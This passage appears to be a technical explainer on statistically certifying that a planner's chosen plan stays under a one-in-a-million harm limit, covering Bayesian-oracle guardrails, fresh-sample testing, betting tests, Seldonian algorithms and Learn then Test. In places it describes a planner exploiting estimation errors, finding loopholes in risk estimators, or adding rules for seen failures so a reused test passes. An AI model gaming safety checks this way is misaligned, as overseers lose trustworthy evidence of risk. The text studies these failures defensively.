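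Estimating harm through the safe outcomes is far too noisy when harm is rare. In the two-region example, half the draws are harmless and have a weight of about 2, and the rest add nothing to the safe total, so the standard deviation of each draw's contribution is about 1. Reducing the standard error to one in a million therefore takes about a trillion draws, while crude simulation needs only about a million at this harm probability.

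### Bounds from a run that missed region B

A bound based on the spread of the draws cannot account for harm that the draws never reached. In the two-region example, a typical batch of 10,000 draws misses region B and gives a corrected normal bound of 0.52 in a million, about half the true harm probability.

Screening by this bound therefore removes few of the plans that exploit the gap. Of the 1,000 plans whose harm probability of 1.9 in a million is split equally between A and B, about 905 pass on their estimates. About 820 still pass with the corrected normal bound, which is supposed to limit the chance of any mistake to 5%. Variance penalties have the same weakness. If no draw lands in B, a plan with a harm probability of 0.6 in a million, all in A, scores worse at every λ than a plan with 0.5 in a million in A and ten in a million in B.

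The empirical Bernstein bound avoids this error if the planner uses the largest weight that a harmful draw could have, which is 0.05. The bound for a batch with no draws from region B is then about 124 in a million, so the plan fails. If the planner uses the largest weight in the batch instead, the bound is 0.53 in a million and the plan passes. But with 0.05, even a plan that never causes harm needs 1.2 million draws to pass, and the planner has to know about region B to choose that value.

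Splitting bounds can fail in the same way. If the score leads every particle down one route to harm, the number of removals reflects only that route. The outer sets of Arief and colleagues avoid this problem as long as the monotonicity assumption holds, because they then contain all the harm, and a confidence bound on the probability of an outer set only has to cover chance error.

### The highest harm among plausible theories

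All these bounds assume that the world model is correct. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses uncertainty about the model itself. Its guardrail uses many theories of how the world works, each with a posterior probability given the data so far. It blocks an action if the probability of harm is too high under any sufficiently plausible theory.

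To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. Suppose five theories have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%, and α is 0.1. The guardrail keeps the top three. If a plan's harm probability under those three is 0.1, 0.5 and 5 in a million, the bound is 5 in a million and the guardrail blocks the plan. If the harm probability is one in a million under each of the other two, the weighted average over all five is about 0.7 in a million, so a planner who used the average would accept the plan.

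If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for all actions at all times. The bound holds for every plan as long as the true theory is among those kept, so the planner doesn't need to correct for the number of plans, and searching for plans with low bounds cannot weaken the guarantee. But the prior must give the true theory some probability, and the guardrail must compute each theory's harm probability correctly. If it uses a sampler that misses region B, the bound is wrong for that plan under every theory.

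A very low limit also requires a lot of data. With 1,000 equally likely theories and δ = 5%, α has to be below 0.00005. Suppose one theory gives an action a one-in-a-million chance of harm, another gives it no chance, and they agree on everything else. The guardrail drops the more pessimistic theory only after 9.9 million harmless observations of the action. This is the same number as in crude simulation with 1,000 plans, but here the observations have to come from the real world.

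Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated "exploding bandit", a game in which an agent repeatedly picks one of ten actions to earn rewards. The game ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. There were 1,024 possible theories of how rewards depend on the actions' features. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns for each setting.

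When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average harm probability. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per action, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk give a 93% chance of an explosion.

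They also checked how often the bound was at least as high as the true probability. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theory guaranteed, but mostly for actions that were not very dangerous. For actions with a 50% chance of an explosion, the bound was usually too low. A good record across all actions is therefore weak evidence that the bound holds for the dangerous ones. All the probabilities in this test were far higher than one in a million.

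Bengio and colleagues list several open problems, including how to approximate the posterior and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a learned risk estimator. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address one source of such loopholes, a predictor that itself develops harmful goals. Their guardrail withholds any output that would raise the predicted log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set amount compared with giving no answer. Training never rewards the predictor for the real-world effects of its predictions. Under further assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous despite this guardrail.

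The proof concerns harms that require many coordinated underestimates, or very large ones. It does not cover honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, adversarial queries, or the safety of agents built on the predictor. A single honest mistake can lead a planner that searches thousands of plans for low predicted harm to choose a dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for the predictor's error when comparing its output with a threshold. With a one-in-a-million limit, that error would have to be smaller than one in a million. The margin also has to hold for the plan the search selects, but their error bound can fail for a small share of queries.

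## Re-estimating the chosen plan on fresh samples

Screening with corrected bounds requires strong evidence about every plan on the list, although the planner will carry out only one. The planner can use far less computation by searching with rough estimates, choosing one plan, and testing it on simulations that were not used to choose it.

### The procedure

1. Search the candidates with one set of simulations and choose a plan.
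2. Freeze the plan. Any later change, however small, makes it a new plan.
3. Fix the test before running it: the sampler, the number of runs, the confidence level and the pass mark. For example, the planner might decide on 3 million crude runs and pass the plan only if none of them ends in harm.
4. Run the test with new random numbers.
5. Carry out the plan if its upper confidence bound is below the harm limit. Otherwise do nothing.

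Step 5 should not use the estimate from the search. In the thousand-plan example with σ = 1, every plan's harm probability is ten times the limit, but the chosen plan's estimate is typically 13 times too low. A fresh estimate with the same noise is correct on average and falls below the limit only 3.6% of the time. If the planner averages the old and new estimates, the result falls below the limit about 6% of the time.

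### Why the test needs no correction

Let D be everything that happened in the search, A the plan it returned, and U the upper bound computed from the fresh samples. The bound is valid if, for any plan fixed in advance, the chance that it falls below the plan's true harm probability is at most δ.

1. Once D is known, A is one particular plan. The fresh samples are independent of D, so they behave as if the planner had named that plan before simulating anything.
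2. If A is over the limit L, it can pass only if U < L ≤ p_A, which means that the bound is too low. Given D, the chance of this is at most δ.
3. This is true for every possible D, so it is also true on average:

P(p_A ≥ L and U < L) ≤ δ.

The number of plans doesn't appear in the proof, so the result is the same for a search over ten plans or a billion. It holds even if the search exploits errors in its estimates.

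The guarantee limits the chance of approving an unsafe plan, but it doesn't limit the share of approved plans that are unsafe. Suppose that over many searches, 10% of the chosen plans have a tenth of the maximum allowed harm probability and 90% are exactly at the limit. If approval requires 3 million harmless runs, 74% of the safer plans pass and 5% of those at the limit do, so 38% of all approved plans are at the limit. A good search is still needed for most approvals to be correct.

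### Cost and the chance of passing

Showing with 95% confidence that one plan's harm probability is below one in a million takes 3 million crude Monte Carlo runs with no harm, or 35 days at one second per run. Screening all 1,000 plans with bounds corrected for multiple comparisons takes up to 9.9 billion runs, or 314 years.

A test that allows no harmful runs often rejects safe plans. Allowing a few reduces this problem, but the test must then include more runs to keep the same confidence.

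| Harmful runs allowed | Runs in the test | Chance that a plan at half the limit passes | Chance at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 39% | 97% |
| 10 | 17.0 million | 77% | practically 100% |

The planner can stop testing as soon as a plan exceeds the allowed number of harmful runs, because stopping early to reject a plan never creates a false pass. Bad plans therefore take relatively few runs to test. If no harmful runs are allowed, a plan whose harm probability is ten times the limit fails after 100,000 runs on average.

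### Retries bring selection back

If the chosen plan fails its re-estimate, the planner will want to test the next one. In the thousand-plan example, about 36 plans pass on their first estimates. If the planner re-tests all of them, each with a fresh point estimate as noisy as the first, there is a 73% chance that at least one passes again. The fresh estimates are unbiased, but the planner is again selecting plans whose estimates are low by chance.

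A proper bound makes this much less likely for plans far over the limit. A plan at 10 in a million has practically no chance of 3 million harmless runs, however many such plans the planner tries. The danger comes from plans close to the limit. If the planner tries 20 plans exactly at the limit, a 95% test has a 64% chance of falsely passing at least one. For 20 plans at twice the limit, the chance is 5%.

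### Error budgets and testing order

The simplest protection is to decide in advance how many attempts to allow and divide δ among them. If δ is 5% and is divided equally, each attempt needs 4.1 million harmless runs to pass when three are allowed, and 6.0 million when 20 are allowed. Only the plans that reach the test count toward the correction, so if all 36 survivors are retested, each needs 6.6 million harmless runs to pass, compared with 9.9 million if the correction covered the whole list.

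The shares can be unequal. A planner that is confident in its first choice might give the first test 4% and keep 1% for a second. The first test then needs 3.2 million harmless runs, and the second needs 4.6 million.

Fixed-sequence testing does not divide δ, because it stops at the first failure, whereas a planner who retries continues after one. *Learn then Test* includes a version that learns the order from one part of the data and tests on the other. A planner could use the search to rank five plans from the safest-looking to the most rewarding, test them in that order on fresh samples at the full 5%, and carry out the last one that passes. If each plan's harm probability is a tenth of the limit, all five pass with probability 22% if the tests allow no harmful runs and 65% if each allows one.

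*Learn then Test* also describes a more general method in which the planner reassigns a passing plan's share of δ to other plans. Suppose two plans start with 2.5% each. The first needs 3.7 million harmless runs to pass. If it passes, the second can use the full 5% and needs only 3.0 million. The planner has to fix the rules for reassigning shares before seeing the test results.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

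Ordinary bounds require a fixed number of runs, or a fixed number of planned checks. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, explain a type of test that the planner can check after every run. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the plan is over the limit. The planner starts with a wealth of 1 and after each run multiplies it by

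1 + μ(L − h),

where h is 1 if the run ended in harm and 0 otherwise, and μ sets the size of the bet. If the plan is at or over the limit, this factor averages at most 1. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the wealth has at most a chance δ of ever reaching 1/δ. At 95% confidence, the plan passes when the wealth reaches 20.

With μ = 1, this is nearly the same as the test that allows no harm. The wealth reaches 20 after 3.0 million harmless runs, and one harmful run wipes it out. With μ = 0.5, reaching 20 takes 6.0 million harmless runs, but a harmful run only halves the wealth, and another 1.4 million harmless runs restore it. At this setting, a plan whose harm probability is half the limit passes after about 20 million runs on average, and almost every such plan passes eventually.

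Setting μ to 1 − p/L gives the fastest growth, but the planner doesn't know this value. Farzaneh and Simeone describe ways to adjust the bet using the losses observed so far. The guarantee holds as long as each bet depends only on earlier runs.

A tester can also multiply the wealth from separate tests of the same plan. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) describes this way of combining evidence from later experiments. If a plan ended one test with a wealth of 8, it needs a further factor of 2.5 on new samples to reach 20. Switching to a different plan starts a new attempt, with a wealth of 1 and its own share of δ.

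### Seldonian algorithms

Machine learning researchers have built the split between choosing and testing into a family of algorithms, which Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) call Seldonian in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. The user sets a tolerated error δ and defines a measure g that is above zero when behaviour is unacceptable. The algorithm must return an acceptable solution with probability at least 1 − δ. For a harm limit, g would be p − L.

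Thomas and colleagues' regression algorithm uses 20% of the data to select one candidate solution and 80% to test its safety. If the upper bound from the safety test is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". They considered letting the algorithm choose among all solutions whose individual bounds look acceptable, but showed that the chance of an unsafe choice can then be as high as δ times the number of solutions. With δ = 5%, this limit reaches 100% at 20 solutions, so it no longer guarantees anything.

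Candidate selection also predicts whether each solution will pass the safety test. Because the search favours solutions that look good on its own data, the algorithm doubles the margin for error in this prediction. A planner with a harm limit has a similar reason to search for plans whose harm probability is well below the limit, since even a plan at half the limit usually fails a short test.

Thomas and colleagues' insulin experiment is the closest to the planner's problem. The task was to improve a rule for how much insulin a simulated person with type 1 diabetes should inject before meals. A standard algorithm used importance sampling on data collected under the old rule to estimate how well each candidate rule would perform, and returned the one with the best estimate. It often chose rules that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The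 Seldonian version could improve on the old rule with one to five months of data. It never chose such a rule in 200 trials, which puts its failure rate below 1.5% with 95% confidence.

They also predicted the university grades of 43,303 students in Brazil from entrance exam scores. Three standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian algorithms kept the difference in average error between men and women within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% probability.

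Thomas and colleagues' standard safety tests are unsuitable for a one-in-a-million limit. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded outcome, would need 1.5 trillion harmless runs. Student's t-test needs less data but assumes the average is normally distributed, so they call algorithms that use it "quasi-Seldonian". Like the normal bound, the t-test gives a bound of zero when no run is harmful. The exact bound for counted harm avoids both problems.

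Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the approach to language models. They trained a model to be helpful while keeping its average harmfulness, as scored by another model, below a threshold. They made this constraint stricter than necessary during training, then tested the finished model on held-out prompts.

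In 30 trials with a tolerated error of 10%, the method of Chittepu and colleagues never returned an unsafe model. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials show that the training produced safe candidates, not that the test catches unsafe ones. A larger experiment used 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the safety test. In one trial at each of five thresholds, their method met all five, while an earlier method without a safety test missed the two strictest. Even if none of 4,000 responses were harmful, the 95% upper bound on the probability of harm would be about 750 times a one-in-a-million limit. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test.

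### Learn then Test and its successors

A Seldonian algorithm usually tests one candidate. *Learn then Test* instead tests many settings of a trained model, correcting for multiple testing, and returns every one that passes. As with corrected bounds, the guarantee covers all the returned settings at once, so the user can pick any of them, even using the same data.

In one experiment, the model had to flag unfamiliar images and give reliable labels to the rest, with a tolerated error of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the chosen settings broke the limits 10% of the time, the maximum allowed. In another, an object detector had 6,250 combinations of three thresholds, and the method controlled three error rates at once. The strictest limit in the experiments was 1%.

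*Learn then Test* warns that its guarantees apply only to the average over all cases, and the same is true of a harm limit. A plan that causes harm in 1% of severe storms can still meet a one-in-a-million limit if such storms occur in only one run in 20,000.

Farzaneh and Simeone describe several later versions. Pareto testing first discards every setting that another setting beats on all the goals, then tests the rest in a fixed order. Another version arranges the tests in a graph based on prior beliefs about which settings are more reliable. The guarantee holds even if those beliefs are wrong. In an experiment on prompts for language models, this version certified shorter prompts than the earlier methods could.

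Some of these methods control the false discovery rate, the expected share of returned settings that are unsafe. That is too weak for a planner who carries out only one plan. If a method always returns 20 plans and only the one with the highest reward is unsafe, its false discovery rate is 5%, but a planner who picks the plan with the highest reward will choose the unsafe one every time.

Adaptive Learn then Test uses the betting method to combine searching and testing. In each round, it uses the results so far to choose which candidates to simulate next, and it stops when enough of them have passed. With 1,000 plans, the wealth has to reach 20,000 instead of 20, which takes 9.9 million harmless runs. Runs of the winning plan from the search count toward that total. A fresh test discards them but needs only 3.0 million new harmless runs, so it takes fewer additional runs unless the search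 has already simulated the winner more than about 7 million times.

### Dividing the budget between search and test

More search runs make the chosen plan more likely to be safe, and more test runs make a safe plan more likely to pass. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plans each have a harm probability of one in 100,000, the other 900 each have a probability of one in ten million, and the unsafe plans all have higher rewards. The planner simulates the plans in order from highest reward to lowest, running each one until it causes harm or completes enough harmless runs. It sends the first plan that completes enough harmless runs to the fresh test.

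If 500,000 harmless runs are enough to end the search, it takes about 7.5 million runs on average, but the chosen plan is safe only 51% of the time. Requiring one million harmless runs raises this to 99.5% and lengthens the search to about 11 million runs. If the chosen plan is then tested on fresh samples and approved only when no run is harmful, the chance of ending with an approved safe plan is 74%. Allowing one harmful run in the test raises that chance to 91%. The search and test together then take about 16 million runs, about 30% of them in the test.

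The split between searching and testing changes if the search uses a faster sampler. With 540 importance-sampling draws per plan, searching the whole list takes 540,000 draws. A crude Monte Carlo test of 4.7 million runs then accounts for 90% of the total.

Published splits vary just as widely. Thomas and colleagues kept 80% of their data for the test, and Chittepu and colleagues about 5%. Huang and colleagues divided their budget equally between finding the most probable harmful input and estimating the probability, but they did so to simplify the analysis. Unlike a fixed dataset, a simulator can produce more samples. The planner can therefore set the size of the test first, based on the harm limit and the desired chance that a safe plan passes, and use the rest of the budget for the search.

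### How test samples leak into the search

The proof requires the fresh samples to be independent of everything that shaped the plan. A planner can break this condition by accident, for example by running the search and the test with the same default random seed. If the search picked a plan because it caused no harm on 3 million particular seeds, the plan will pass again on those seeds.

Seeing the details of a failed test is just as damaging if the planner then reuses the samples. A plan with ten times the allowed harm probability causes harm in about 30 of 3 million runs. A planner who can see those runs could add a special rule for each of the 30 situations. The revised plan would pass the same test with no harmful runs, but its true harm probability would hardly change.

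Reusing samples does less damage when the planner gets less feedback. Suppose the planner learns only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass. It can reach its fifth attempt only after four failures, so the search results and the planner's rules determine in advance which five plans it could submit. Correcting for five plans is then enough even if all the attempts use the same samples, and each plan needs 4.6 million harmless runs. If the planner also learns the number of harmful runs, and each failed test can have 30 different counts, it could submit any of about 840,000 plans within five attempts. Correcting for that many plans raises the requirement to 16.6 million harmless runs.

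Drawing new samples for every attempt is safer. The planner can then study each failure in full and use it to improve the next plan, and the error budget has to cover only the number of attempts.

### Which sampler to use for the test

Fresh samples remove the effect of selection, but the proof also needs a valid bound, and a sampler that misses some of the harm doesn't provide one. In the two-region example, suppose the search chose a plan with a harm probability of 0.5 in a million in region A and 10 in a million in region B because its batch had no draws from B. The proposal puts only one draw in 100,000 in B, so a fresh batch of 10,000 draws from the same proposal misses B again about 90% of the time, and ten fresh batches all miss it 37% of the time.

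| Test of the chosen plan | Simulations | Chance that the plan passes |
|---|---|---|
| Same proposal | 10,000 | 90% |
| New proposal that sends one draw in 1,000 to B | 10,000 | 0.005% |
| Crude sampling, no harm allowed | 100,000 | 35% |
| Crude sampling, no harm allowed | 300,000 | 4% |
| Crude sampling, no harm allowed | 3 million | practically 0% |

A new proposal helps only if it reaches B. Refitting the old proposal to the harmful runs from the search would not make it reach B, because those runs all lie in A. The planner needs another source of ideas about how the plan could fail, such as a search for further harmful inputs or a list of failures from similar systems.

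Switching to a different method, such as splitting, helps to the extent that it misses different kinds of harm. If it misses B half the time, regardless of what the importance sampler did, the plan's chance of passing falls from 90% to about 50%. But two methods can miss the same kind of harm, as a simple cross-entropy sampler and adaptive splitting seem to have done in Arief and colleagues' driving test. Agreement between two methods is good evidence only if there is reason to think they would miss different kinds.

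Crude sampling has no neglected regions, and its bound is exact. It is too slow for a search over 1,000 plans but often fast enough for a single final test. With 1,000 computers and one second per run, 3 million runs take 50 minutes. Shorter crude tests can catch plans far over the limit, but they cannot show that a plan meets it. If the limit were one in a billion, a crude test would need 3 billion harmless runs, and the planner would again have to rely on a faster method and its assumptions.

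No sampler corrects a wrong world model. Some of the cylinders that del Rosario and colleagues designed were too weak because the material specimens were unrepresentative. New simulations based on the same estimates would repeat that error, so a weak design would appear to meet its target every time. The designer needs new specimens to find the error.
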